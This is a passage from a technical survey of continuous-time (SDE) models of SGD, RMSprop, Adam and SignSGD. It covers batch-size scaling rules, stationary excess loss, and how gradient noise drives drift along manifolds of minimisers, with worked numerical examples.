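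The average v covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps. If β₂ stayed fixed while the learning rate η shrank, those steps would take up less and less continuous time, and the limiting equation would lose v's dependence on past gradients. The derivations therefore let β₂ approach 1 as η approaches zero. This also makes v nearly deterministic. For Gaussian noise around an average gradient of zero, v typically fluctuates by 32% of its mean at β₂ = 0.9 and by 3% at β₂ = 0.999.

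### When noise dominates the gradient

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that SDEs approximate RMSprop and Adam. Earlier work had argued this only informally. They start with one parameter whose average gradient ḡ is constant and whose batch noise has standard deviation σ. RMSprop's running average of squared gradients, v, then settles near ḡ² + σ². If σ is much larger than ḡ, √v is about σ, and RMSprop moves the parameter by −ηg/σ at each step, where η is the learning rate and g is the batch gradient. After k steps, the displacement has mean −kηḡ/σ and variance kη². If the noise level changes, both stay the same only if η is proportional to 1/σ and k to 1/η². Since σ is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, η must grow as √B.

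If ḡ is much larger than σ, the displacement has size kη and variance kη²σ²/ḡ². Keeping both fixed as η shrinks would require σ to grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the gradient is larger. Malladi and colleagues therefore assume that noise dominates. Their SDE for RMSprop is

dθ = −P⁻¹(∇L(θ) dt + σ₀ Σ(θ)^½ dW)

du = c₂(diag Σ(θ) − u) dt

Here u = Bv is the rescaled average, σ₀ = η/√B, c₂ = (1 − β₂)/η², and P is the diagonal matrix with entries σ₀√u + ηε. One step corresponds to a time of η². u moves towards the noise variance of a single example. The squared average gradient does not contribute because it is negligible when noise dominates.

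In Adam's SDE the noise reaches θ only through m:

dθ = −(√γ₂/γ₁) P⁻¹m dt

dm = c₁(∇L(θ) − m) dt + c₁σ₀ Σ(θ)^½ dW

The equation for u is unchanged. Here c₁ = (1 − β₁)/η², and the factors γᵢ = 1 − exp(−cᵢt) reproduce Adam's correction for starting its moving averages at zero. This correction also multiplies ε in P by √γ₂. For both optimisers, the expected value of a smooth function of the optimiser's state differs from its expected value under the SDE by at most Cη² over T/η² steps. For Adam, this bound holds only after a fixed initial time, because the corrections change abruptly during the first steps.

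The proof keeps σ₀ fixed as η shrinks, so B must shrink in proportion to η². Starting from η = 0.001 and B = 256, four halvings of η reduce the batch to one example, and real training cannot follow the limit any further. The noise assumption also does not always hold. When Malladi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the noise exceeded the average gradient for small batches, but for large batches it did so only towards the end of training.

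### The square-root scaling rule

The SDE stays the same if σ₀, c₁, c₂ and ηε stay the same. When the batch size is multiplied by κ, keeping them fixed requires multiplying η by √κ, multiplying 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ, and dividing ε by √κ. For κ = 4, η doubles, 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ quadruple, and ε halves.

| Setting | Original run | Batch four times larger |
|---|---|---|
| B | 256 | 1,024 |
| η | 0.001 | 0.002 |
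| β₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| β₂ | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ε | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Steps for the same amount of data | 10,000 | 2,500 |

If β₁ starts at 0.9, the rule sets it to 0 at κ = 10 and makes it negative for larger κ. Malladi and colleagues started from β₁ = 0.999 in their CIFAR-10 scaling experiments with Adam, which allows much larger κ. Test accuracy differed by at most 3 percentage points between batches of 256 and 8,192. Language models based on RoBERTa and GPT also trained similarly across batch sizes. A linear rule did about as well as the square-root rule on CIFAR-10 but clearly worse on the larger ImageNet dataset.

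They tested the SDE itself by adapting SVAG, the two-batch method for simulating SGD's SDE. Their version multiplies the noise by l, divides η by l and takes l² steps for each original step. For a ResNet-50 classifier, the trace of the noise covariance, the gradient norm and the accuracies stayed close to those of ordinary Adam for l up to 8. These runs used real batch noise, so they support the approximation at practical settings.

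### SignSGD and its three phases

SignSGD moves each parameter by η against the sign of its gradient. RMSprop reduces to SignSGD when β₂ = 0 and ε = 0, because v is then the latest squared gradient. SignSGD stores no history, so it needs no extra state variable, and its SDE is the simplest illustration of how noise enters an adaptive step.

Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, derived this equation. Suppose a parameter has average gradient G and Gaussian batch noise with standard deviation σ. The average sign is the probability of a positive gradient minus the probability of a negative one, which equals erf(Y) with Y = G/(√2σ). The function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Since the square of a sign is always 1, the variance is 1 − erf(Y)², and the SDE is

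dθ = −erf(Y) dt + √η · √(1 − erf(Y)²) dW

The motion has three phases, and different parameters can be in different phases at the same time.

| Phase | Size of the gradient | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dominates | above 2.12σ | almost constant speed, with little randomness |
| Transition | 1.41σ to 2.12σ | average speed lies between two linear functions of G |
| Noise dominates | below 1.41σ | average speed is about √(2/π)·G/σ |

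The boundaries are approximate. At 1.41σ the true average speed is 0.84, while the linear formula gives 1.13, so the formula is accurate only well inside the noise-dominated phase.

For example, if L = ½λθ² with λ = 1, σ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and a start at θ = 1, SignSGD spends about 790 steps in the gradient-dominated phase and 80 in the transition. In the noise-dominated phase that follows, the average distance to the minimum shrinks by a factor of e roughly every 125 steps. SGD with the same η needs 1,000 steps for the same reduction. If σ rises to 1, SignSGD needs about 1,250 steps in the noise-dominated phase, while SGD still needs 1,000 because noise adds random motion to SGD without slowing its average progress.

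### Excess loss at stationarity

Around the minimum of L = ½λθ², SGD's SDE gives an average excess loss of ησ²/4. SignSGD has drift −√(2/π)·λθ/σ there, and each sign has a variance of about 1. To leading order, the variance V of θ under SignSGD therefore obeys

dV/dt = −2√(2/π)·(λ/σ)V + η

Its variance settles at V = √(π/2)·ησ/(2λ), and its average excess loss is

½λV = √(π/2)·ησ/4 ≈ 0.31ησ

Doubling the noise therefore quadruples SGD's excess loss but only doubles SignSGD's. More noise makes SGD's random steps larger, while SignSGD's steps keep the same length and only their average pull towards the minimum weakens. The approximation requires ηλ to be much smaller than σ.

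SignSGD also tolerates noise with infinite variance. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues find that under one such distribution, Student's t with two degrees of freedom, the drift coefficient drops only from √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 to √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, while SGD diverges. This result does not depend on whether real gradient noise is heavy-tailed, a question that remains disputed.

### Adam, RMSprop and weight decay

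The SDE that Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive for RMSprop keeps the squared average gradient that Malladi and colleagues leave out. For batches of B examples it is

dθ = −P⁻¹(∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^½ dW)

dv = ρ((∇L(θ))² + diag Σ(θ)/B − v) dt

with ρ = (1 − β₂)/η and P now the diagonal matrix with entries √v + ε. One step corresponds to a time of η, and the noise does not have to grow as η shrinks. The equation of Malladi and colleagues, on this time scale, is the special case in which the squared gradient is no larger than order η.

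Near a minimum, √v is about σ. RMSprop then has drift −λθ/σ and random steps of typical size η, so its excess loss is ησ/4. Adam has the same excess loss to leading order. For both methods, as for SignSGD, the excess loss grows with σ rather than σ².

RMSpropW and AdamW add decoupled weight decay, which subtracts ηwθ from the parameters at each step without dividing it by √v. If the minimum is at θ = 0, the drift becomes −(λ/σ + w)θ and the excess loss is

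ηλσ/(4(λ + wσ))

This never exceeds ηλ/(4w), however strong the noise. With η = 0.01, λ = 1 and w = 0.1, the leading-order formulas give the following excess losses.

| σ | SGD | SignSGD | RMSprop and Adam | RMSpropW and AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000025 | 0.00031 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.023 |

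Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues ran SGD, SignSGD, Adam and AdamW for 100,000 steps on a two-parameter quadratic, at noise levels from 0.01 to 100, and the average losses matched their predictions. The comparison uses the same η for every optimiser, but an engineer could reduce SGD's η when the noise is strong, so the table does not show which method does best after tuning.

The upper limit for AdamW also depends on where the minimum is. If it lies at θ = 1 instead of 0, weight decay pulls the average position down to λ/(λ + wσ). At σ = 10 in the example above, the average position is ½, and this displacement alone adds 0.125 to the loss, ten times the value in the table. Strong noise weakens the pull of the gradient but not that of the decay, which helps only if small parameters also give a low loss.

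Adding the penalty ½wθ² to the loss has a different effect, because Adam then also divides the penalty's gradient by √v. The excess loss again grows in proportion to σ, as Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

They also ran AdamW on a landscape with two minima, using six combinations of β₁ and β₂. Three combinations led to one minimum and three to the other, while the final loss within each minimum did not depend on β₁ or β₂. Which minimum AdamW reaches can therefore depend on how long past gradients influence its updates. Every run had the same noise level, so the experiment does not isolate the role of noise in selecting the minimum.

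### How well the equations track training

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues compared their SDEs with training runs of a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a small transformer and a ResNet. The SDEs' loss curves closely matched those from training, and for RMSprop and Adam they matched better than the curves from Malladi and colleagues' SDEs.

Two features of the experiments limit what this agreement shows. The training runs used full-batch gradients with added Gaussian noise, so they did not test whether real batch noise is close enough to Gaussian. The simulations also advanced the SDEs in time steps of η, which makes the simulated RMSprop equation nearly identical to RMSprop itself, except that it updates v with the expected squared gradient instead of the random one. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the squared average gradient matters at these noise levels,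 but it barely tests the replacement of discrete steps by continuous time. The SVAG experiments test this more directly.

### The objection to scaling rules read off an SDE

The linear scaling rule for SGD and the square-root rule for Adam both come from keeping an SDE unchanged. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues object that an unchanged equation does not mean unchanged training. Under the linear rule, which makes both η and B κ times larger, each step covers κ times as much continuous time. They prefer to keep the original time scale and write

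dθ = −κ∇L dt + κ√(η/(κB)) Σ^½ dW

which shows that training is κ times faster per step. They then derive the linear rule by requiring the final loss to stay the same. This part of the objection is mostly about which clock to use, since the usual rule compares runs after equal numbers of examples rather than equal numbers of steps.

They also point out that the square-root rule can change the starting point of the SDE. Because u = Bv, the same initial v gives a four times larger initial u when the batch is four times larger. This difference arises if v starts above zero, but its effect fades as the initial value's weight in the average decays. With the usual start at v = 0, u starts at zero for every batch size. The more serious limitation is the noise-dominated assumption, which may fail during much of large-batch training.

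For AdamW they propose a different rule, which multiplies η, w, 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by √κ when the batch size grows by a factor of κ. For κ = 4, w doubles and β₁ goes from 0.9 to 0.8, whereas the rule of Malladi and colleagues would lower β₁ to 0.6. That rule keeps the number of examples covered by the running averages fixed, while the AdamW rule keeps 1 − β proportional to η.

They tested both rules on a language model with 160 million parameters, increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 sequences. Their rule gave the lowest test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for all nine starting combinations of β₁ and β₂. The gap was often small, such as 19.2 against 19.6 when both versions doubled w. It was much larger when the older rule lowered β₁ to 0.6, reaching 23.4 against 185 in one case. However, the larger-batch runs took as many steps as the originals and so processed four times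 as much data, whereas the older rule reduces the number of steps to keep the amount of data fixed. The experiment therefore shows which settings trained better but doesn't establish which rule better preserves the original run.

### Changed assumptions in 2025 and 2026

The two SDEs for RMSprop differ because they let the batch size and β₂ change differently as η shrinks. Callisti, Romito and Triggiano (2025), in *Effective Continuous Equations for Adaptive SGD*, use a heuristic argument to find the full family of useful choices:

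1 − β₂ ∝ η^(1+a) and B ∝ η^(2a), with a between 0 and 1

At a = 1 this gives the noise-dominated equation of Malladi and colleagues. At a = 0 the batch size is fixed and the squared average gradient remains. The first-order equation for θ then has no random term, so noise affects θ only through the size of v. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues include a random term, which is consistent with this result because equations with and without the term can both be first-order approximations, as the conventional SDE and gradient flow are for SGD.

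Callisti and colleagues also derive second-order equations, in which v has a random term driven by an independent Wiener process. One random batch determines both the gradient and its square, but if the gradient noise z is symmetric, z and z² are uncorrelated, and over many steps their accumulated fluctuations behave like independent random paths. One of the RMSprop equations generally requires Σ^½ to be invertible, which they acknowledge is false for overparameterised networks. With N training examples, gradient noise spans at most N − 1 directions, fewer than the number of parameters. The numerical checks use a model with only six parameters.

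The standard SDEs also do not capture the largest stable step size. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2025) addresses this for SGD by changing the drift to −∇L + ½ηH∇L, where the added term has the opposite sign from the usual second-order correction. On the quadratic ½λθ², the new drift is −λ(1 − ½ηλ)θ, which is stable only when ηλ < 2, exactly as in SGD. With constant noise, the stationary variance is ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), which also matches SGD exactly. The new SDE is still only a first-order approximation.

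The paper also lets the curvature grow with the gradient and allows heavy-tailed noise when several machines run SignSGD together. In an experiment with noise so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, SignSGD stayed stable but did not converge with a constant step, and it converged when the step shrank as 1/√(k + 1).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, add learning-rate schedules and assume that the noise covariance equals the Hessian. They study regression with independent features and random label noise. In the noise-dominated phase, σ is then proportional to √λ in a direction with curvature λ, so SignSGD's rate of progress, λ/σ, is also proportional to √λ. If two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, SGD's rates differ by a factor of 100 and SignSGD's by only 10. The noise therefore acts as a preconditioner and speeds up learning in flat directions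 relative to steep ones, but the effect of earlier noise takes longer to decay under SignSGD.

Their analysis supports a square-root rule for the learning rate on easier tasks, but only over a limited range of batch sizes. With D training examples, the largest batch that preserves small-batch performance grows as D^(1 − 1/(2α)) for SignSGD and D^(1 − 1/α) for SGD, where α describes the task. For D = 1,000,000 and α = 1.25, these are about 4,000 and 16, up to unknown constants. These results are for a regression model, and a neural network's noise may not match its curvature as closely as it does in that model.

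### Why these equations do not select a point on the manifold

The stationary losses above assume a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. On a manifold of minimisers, the curvature λ is zero in some directions, so the formula V = ησ/(2λ) for Adam has no finite value in those directions.

For the curve of minima xy = 1 with random label errors of ±½, the SDE predicts that RMSprop started at (4, ¼) will keep returning to that point, even though (1, 1) is much flatter. Near the curve, the gradient noise has standard deviation ½y in x and ½x in y. Once v has settled, RMSprop divides by these values, so the noise moves both parameters by the same amount, ±η. The same division turns the gradient of the loss, (xy − 1)(y, x), into 2(xy − 1)(1, 1). Noise and drift therefore both act along a line on which x − y is constant, so RMSprop moves back and forth along the line through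 (4, ¼).

Small changes in v during these fluctuations can disturb the balance, but their effect is of order η per unit of time, so they move RMSprop only a short distance along the curve over the T/η steps that the conventional SDE covers. The theorem of Malladi and colleagues covers T/η² steps, but these produce the same amount of motion, because the noise in their limit grows as 1/η and dividing by √v then reduces the effective step size to order η². At a fixed noise level, RMSprop takes about 1/η² ordinary steps to shift noticeably along the curve, as SGD does.

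## How noise moves SGD along a set of equally good solutions

The full-batch gradient is zero at a minimiser, but the gradient on a noisy batch may not be, so SGD can keep moving after the loss has stopped falling. Each noisy step moves it slightly off the manifold of minimisers, and the gradient then pulls it back. Where the curvature changes along the manifold, SGD on average returns to a slightly different point from the one it left. These small shifts can add up and carry SGD a long way along the manifold without changing the training loss.

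### Why the return is biased

Suppose SGD starts at (4, ¼) with η = 0.01, again on the loss L = ½(xy − 1)², with a fresh label error of +½ or −½ at each step. The first step leads to about (4.001, 0.27) or (3.999, 0.23), with equal probability. The x component of the gradient, (xy − 1)y, is 0.0217 at the first point and −0.0185 at the second. These values don't cancel because y is larger at the point where xy exceeds 1. Their average is positive, so the next step reduces x on average, which moves SGD towards (1, 1).

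In general, let θ* be a point on the manifold and e a small displacement from it. The gradient at the displaced point is

∇L(θ* + e) ≈ He + ½∇³L[e, e]

where ∇³L[e, e] is the vector whose i-th entry is the sum of (∂³L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ∂θₖ)eⱼeₖ over all j and k. The first term, He, has no component along the manifold, and it averages to zero if e does. The second term is the same for e and −e, so it does not average out. It is the gradient of ½eᵀHe with e held fixed, and it therefore points towards places where the curvature in the direction of e is higher. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, towards lower curvature.

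The fluctuations around a minimum have a covariance V of order η, as the conventional SDE predicts. The average of the second term is therefore also of order η, and multiplying it by the learning rate η gives an average shift of order η² per step. These shifts add up to a noticeable movement after about 1/η² steps.

### The slow SDE

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, separate the slow drift from the fast fluctuation by tracking Φ(θ), the point on the manifold that gradient flow would reach from θ. Moving along the gradient leaves Φ unchanged, so only the noise can change it. With the help of a 1991 theorem by Katzenberger, they prove that SGD's position after t/η² steps converges in distribution, as η approaches zero, to the solution of an SDE on the manifold. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than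 SGD?*, write this slow SDE compactly as

dζ = P( (1/√B) Σ_∥^½ dW − (1/(2B)) ∇³L(ζ)[Σ̂] dt )

ζ is a point on the manifold, and one step of SGD corresponds to a time of η². P projects each small movement back onto the manifold, and Σ_∥ is the part of the noise covariance that lies along the manifold. Σ̂ is the rest of the covariance, written in the basis of the Hessian's eigenvectors, with each (i, j) entry divided by λᵢ + λⱼ, where λᵢ and λⱼ are the corresponding eigenvalues. ∇³L[Σ̂] is the earlier sum with the entries of Σ̂ in place of eⱼeₖ.

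The first term of the slow SDE is diffusion along the manifold, where the gradient is zero. The second is the drift caused by the biased return. Both terms come from gradient noise, whereas the drift in the conventional SDE comes from the gradient of the loss. At η = 0.01, the conventional SDE covers about 1/η = 100 steps and the slow SDE about 1/η² = 10,000, up to constant factors.

Gu and colleagues describe the drift as a semi-gradient of ⟨H, Σ̂⟩/(2B), where ⟨H, Σ̂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The full gradient would include the changes in both H and Σ̂ along the manifold, but the drift includes only the change in H. For example, suppose there is one curved direction with curvature λ, and the noise in it has constant variance s². Then Σ̂ = s²/(2λ), so ⟨H, Σ̂⟩ = ½s² everywhere and the full gradient is zero, but the drift still reduces λ.

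SGD need not minimise any fixed quantity as it moves along the set of equally good solutions. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) gives an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

### Label noise turns the drift into descent on the trace

The simplest case is label noise that is redrawn at every step. Suppose the loss is the average of ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², where fᵢ is the model's output for example i and yᵢ is its target. The Hessian H is then the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ. On the manifold, the model fits every example, so the second term is zero and H is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. A random label error δ with variance σ² adds −δ∇fᵢ to the gradient, and the covariance of this term is σ² times the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. The gradient noise covariance Σ therefore equals σ²H on the manifold.

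This noise has no component along the manifold, so the diffusion disappears. In a direction with curvature λ the noise variance is σ²λ, and dividing by 2λ gives ½σ². Σ̂ is thus the same in every curved direction, and the slow SDE becomes

dζ = −(σ²/(4B)) ∇_Γ tr H(ζ) dt

where ∇_Γ is the component of the gradient along the manifold. This is ordinary gradient descent on the trace of the Hessian, in continuous time and without randomness.

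The curve xy = 1 provides an exact check. Let r = xy − 1 − δ be the model's error on the noisy target. One step replaces x by x − ηry and y by y − ηrx. After squaring and subtracting, the cross terms cancel and leave

xₖ₊₁² − yₖ₊₁² = (1 − η²r²)(xₖ² − yₖ²)

Gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, so this quantity identifies the point on the curve where SGD would return. Each small step shrinks it, whatever the sign of δ. Near the curve r² is about ¼ on average, so after k steps x² − y² has shrunk by a factor of about exp(−η²k/4), the same rate as in the slow SDE with σ² = ¼. Without label noise, r would go to zero as SGD converged, and movement along the curve would stop.

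Starting at (4, ¼) with η = 0.01, the slow SDE predicts the following path.

| Steps | Time η²k | Point on the curve | Trace of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (4, 0.25) | 16.06 |
| 100 | 0.01 | (4.00, 0.25) | 16.02 |
| 10,000 | 1 | (3.53, 0.28) | 12.57 |
| 40,000 | 4 | (2.46, 0.41) | 6.19 |
| 100,000 | 10 | (1.36, 0.74) | 2.39 |
| 200,000 | 20 | (1.03, 0.97) | 2.00 |

The point hardly moves over the 100 steps that the conventional SDE covers. After 10,000 steps the trace has fallen by about a fifth, and getting close to (1, 1) takes ten to twenty times as many steps. With η = 0.001, every step count in the table would be 100 times larger.

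These predictions are exact only as η approaches zero. Damian and colleagues show that at larger learning rates label-noise SGD descends instead on

−(1/(2η)) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2) = Σᵢ (λᵢ/4 + ηλᵢ²/16 + …)

which penalises large eigenvalues more heavily than the trace does. On xy = 1 this speeds up the drift at (4, ¼) by 9% when η = 0.01 and by 67% when η = 0.05.

They also tested label noise on a ResNet-18 classifying CIFAR-10 images. They started from two solutions with perfect training accuracy, one from full-batch training with 76% test accuracy and one from first training the network on random labels, with 48%. They then ran SGD while replacing labels at random with probability 0.2. The trace of H fell, and test accuracy rose to match that of ordinary SGD from the first solution and to within 1% of it from the second. A larger η strengthened the effect, as predicted. This shows that label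 noise moves a real network away from poor solutions, but it does not prove that flatness caused the improvement, since the trace and the accuracy only changed together.

### When the drift changes the function

In models larger than xy = 1, the drift can also change the function the model computes. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of a label-noise drift in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They trained small two-layer networks on 12 points in the plane. Five runs without label noise fitted the points with noticeably different curves, while ten runs with it produced simple curves made of straight pieces. In one comparison, the fitted curve was about 4.3 long with label noise and 5.2 without, and it simplified long after the training loss had approached zero.

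Their proof was local. According to Li and colleagues, it covers about η^(−1.6) steps, or about 1,600 at η = 0.01, in which the trace falls by an amount of order η^0.4. Damian and colleagues joined many such local analyses to show that SGD approaches a stationary point of the regularised loss. The slow SDE describes the whole path in the limit.

Diagonal linear networks are the main case in which theorists can use the drift to predict performance on new data. Such a network outputs Σⱼ zⱼ(uⱼ² − vⱼ²), where zⱼ are the input features and uⱼ and vⱼ the parameters. It can represent only linear functions, with weights wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², but squaring the parameters changes how it learns. If every feature is +1 or −1, the trace of the Hessian on the manifold is 4Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²). For given weights, the lowest possible trace is 4Σ|wⱼ|, so minimising the trace also minimises the sum of the weights' absolute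 values, which favours sparse solutions (those with few non-zero weights).

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and every target is 1. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) both fit perfectly. The second set has the smallest sum of squares of any perfect fit, and gradient descent from very large initial parameters ends near it. But its trace is at least 6, compared with 4 for the first set, so label noise favours the first set, which is sparse. On the new input (1, 1, 1, 1), the sparse weights give 1 and the others give 0.

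Li and colleagues prove that label-noise SGD recovers a target with κ non-zero weights among d using on the order of κ ln d examples. This holds for almost any initialisation if η is small enough and training runs for a suitable multiple of 1/η² steps. Gradient descent with very large initial parameters needs on the order of d examples. With n examples, its expected squared error is at least (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the target weights. For κ = 100 and d = 1,000,000, κ ln d is about 1,400.

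Full-batch gradient descent can also find sparse solutions if it starts from small parameters, so noise is not necessary for finding them. The theorem shows that label noise removes the dependence on the starting point.

An earlier proof in *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) needed about κ² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a learning rate that changed in three phases. The paper also shows that the kind of noise matters. Gaussian noise that is equal in all directions and independent of the parameters does not lead to a stable distribution around the sparse target, even when the target is zero. In an experiment with the image classifier VGG19 on CIFAR-100, adding such noise to large-batch training reduced the error by around 2%, whereas label noise reduced it by around 15% and matched small-batch training.

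### Ordinary minibatch noise

Under squared error, minibatch noise vanishes wherever the model fits every example, so the slow SDE has neither drift nor diffusion there. Ordinary SGD can still select a different solution from gradient descent, but only before it reaches the manifold.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse this case with an SDE whose noise shrinks with the loss. They prove that, with high probability, SGD's continuous version converges to the solution that gradient flow would select from a smaller initialisation. If all parameters start at size α, the effective starting size for feature j is

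αⱼ = α exp(−2ηsⱼ ∫L dt)

where sⱼ is the average squared value of feature j and the integral adds up the loss over the whole of training. A smaller starting size favours sparser solutions, so the longer the loss stays high, the stronger the effect. For example, if η = 0.01, sⱼ = 1 and the integral is 100, the effective size is 14% of the actual one.

Pesme and colleagues tested the formula by running SGD on 40 examples with 100 features, of which only 5 mattered. They calculated the effective starting sizes from that run, and full-batch gradient descent started from those sizes ended at nearly the same solution as SGD. Noise can therefore influence selection without a long drift at minimal loss, although this proof applies only to one simple family of models. Pesme and colleagues also expect the difference between SGD and gradient descent to vanish for very large initial parameters, in contrast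 to the result for label noise.

### Momentum leaves the slow SDE unchanged

Momentum averages successive gradients, but Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* that it does not change the slow SDE if SGD with and without momentum have the same effective learning rate. For the usual form of momentum with learning rate γ and momentum coefficient β, the matching rate for plain SGD is η = γ/(1 − β).

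Momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps without changing its total. With β = 0.9, a single update has 1/19 the variance of an SGD update. But successive updates are positively correlated, so their random parts build up almost as fast as in SGD. For constant noise, the total variance after any number of steps differs from SGD's by at most about 10 steps' worth of noise.

Damian and colleagues find that momentum of 0.9 makes label-noise regularisation ten times stronger. The two results agree because Damian and colleagues keep γ fixed, so the effective learning rate is ten times larger. On xy = 1, the drift per step would then be about 100 times larger, since it scales with the square of that rate.

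Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on five tasks and found that accuracy with and without momentum differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy was also similar on ImageNet with batches of 1,024, but momentum did better with much larger batches, for which the best learning rate was also larger. On CIFAR-10, simulating smaller steps with SVAG removed most of momentum's advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from large steps and curvature rather than from noise reduction. The experiments did not measure where on the manifold each method ended.

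### How well the assumptions hold

Networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, do not satisfy the usual smoothness assumption everywhere. Even for the diagonal linear network, Li and colleagues needed a separate proof that the label-noise flow converges to the sparse solution, because all the points where the flow could stop lie on the manifold's boundary, where some parameters are zero and the flow is undefined.

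The learning rate must also be small, and the available error bound is weak. Gu and colleagues gave the first error bound for the slow SDE. The bound is of order η^0.25, ignoring logarithmic factors, and requires the manifold to be bounded. Halving it requires a learning rate about 16 times smaller, and training must then last about 256 times longer to cover the same distance.

Their experiments with local SGD provide indirect evidence that the drift matters in practice. In local SGD, several workers each train a copy of the model for a number of steps, then average their parameters. Averaging reduces the random displacement, but the drift depends on the square of each worker's displacement before averaging, which is larger. With K workers and enough steps between averages, the drift is up to K times stronger than in ordinary SGD with the same total batch, while the diffusion is unchanged.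 At the best learning rates for SGD, local SGD improved test accuracy by 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet when both methods started from a partly trained model. The benefit required long enough training and disappeared at large learning rates, which is consistent with the slow SDE. It remains a hypothesis that stronger drift leads to better accuracy.

The noise must also persist when the loss is at its minimum. Label noise guarantees this, but most training does not use it. Blanc and colleagues suggest that hard-to-fit data could have a similar effect, because including each example twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ, is equivalent to adding label noise. No model can fit both copies, so the gradients never all vanish.

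### Large single-pass training

Large language models are often trained on each example only once, so the relevant loss is the expected loss on new text. The noise persists because the next word is never fully predictable. If the model's probabilities matched the true ones, the covariance of the gradient noise would equal the Hessian of the log loss, as with label noise.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The drift along a minimiser manifold begins only once the loss is close to its minimum, but single-pass training may end while the loss is still falling. For SGD with η = 0.0003, one unit of slow time takes 1/η², or about 11 million, steps, so a run of 100,000 steps would cover less than 1% of it. Strong noise or rapidly changing curvature could speed up the drift. Adam, which rescales each step, follows a different slow SDE.

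Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained models on image and language data in a single pass and found that small batches gave no implicit-bias advantage. They conclude that the benefit of small batches in this setting is purely computational, and that SGD takes noisy steps along roughly the path that noiseless gradient descent would follow. Noise could still cause a drift that leaves performance unchanged.

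*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* found that performance on later tasks improved after the loss had converged, which is what a slow drift would produce. But that comparison varies the length of training, not the noise, so it cannot show that noise caused the improvement.

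## How noise moves Adam along the same set

When gradient noise persists at the minimum, Adam drifts along the manifold of minimisers for the same reason as SGD. Noise repeatedly pushes the parameters off the manifold, and on average they return to a slightly different point. However, Adam divides each parameter's gradient by √v, so the parameters return by a different path and drift towards a different kind of flat solution.

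### Why dividing by √v leaves a drift

Suppose RMSprop starts at (4, ¼) on the loss L = ½(xy − 1)², with label errors of ±½, η = 0.01, β₂ = 0.999 and v already settled. Here √v is (0.125, 2), so the first step goes to (4.01, 0.26) or (3.99, 0.24). Both points lie on the line x − y = 3.75. RMSprop would stay on this line if v adjusted immediately, but v averages over about 1,000 steps and has hardly changed, while y has moved by 4% and x by 0.25%. After division by √v, the gradient of the loss is (0.0886, 0.0854) at the first point and (−0.0814, −0.0846) at the second. The average of the two is (0.0036, 0.0004), so on average the next step reduces x by more than y, and x − y falls.

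For small η, this effect multiplies x − y by exp(−η²k/2) over k steps. Both RMSprop and SGD move toward (1, 1), but after 10,000 steps with the same η, RMSprop reaches about (2.65, 0.38) and SGD reaches (3.53, 0.28). SGD's drift is proportional to the variance of the label errors, while RMSprop's rate does not depend on that variance. Larger errors move the parameters farther from the curve, but they also raise √v, which weakens the pull back toward it, and these two effects cancel.

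The drift requires v to change slowly. With β₂ = 0, RMSprop becomes SignSGD, which moves x and y by equal amounts as long as both are positive, so x − y never changes and there is no drift.

### The slow SDE for adaptive methods

In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li and colleagues extend the slow SDE from SGD to a general class of adaptive methods:

mₖ₊₁ = β₁mₖ + (1 − β₁)gₖ

vₖ₊₁ = β₂vₖ + (1 − β₂)V(gₖgₖᵀ)

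θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η S(vₖ₊₁)mₖ₊₁

The linear function V selects which products of gradient entries the method averages, and S turns the averages into a preconditioner. For Adam, V takes the diagonal of gₖgₖᵀ, and S(v) is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/(√v + ε). If S always returns the identity matrix, the method is SGD with momentum. The class does not include weight decay or Adam's correction for starting its averages at zero.

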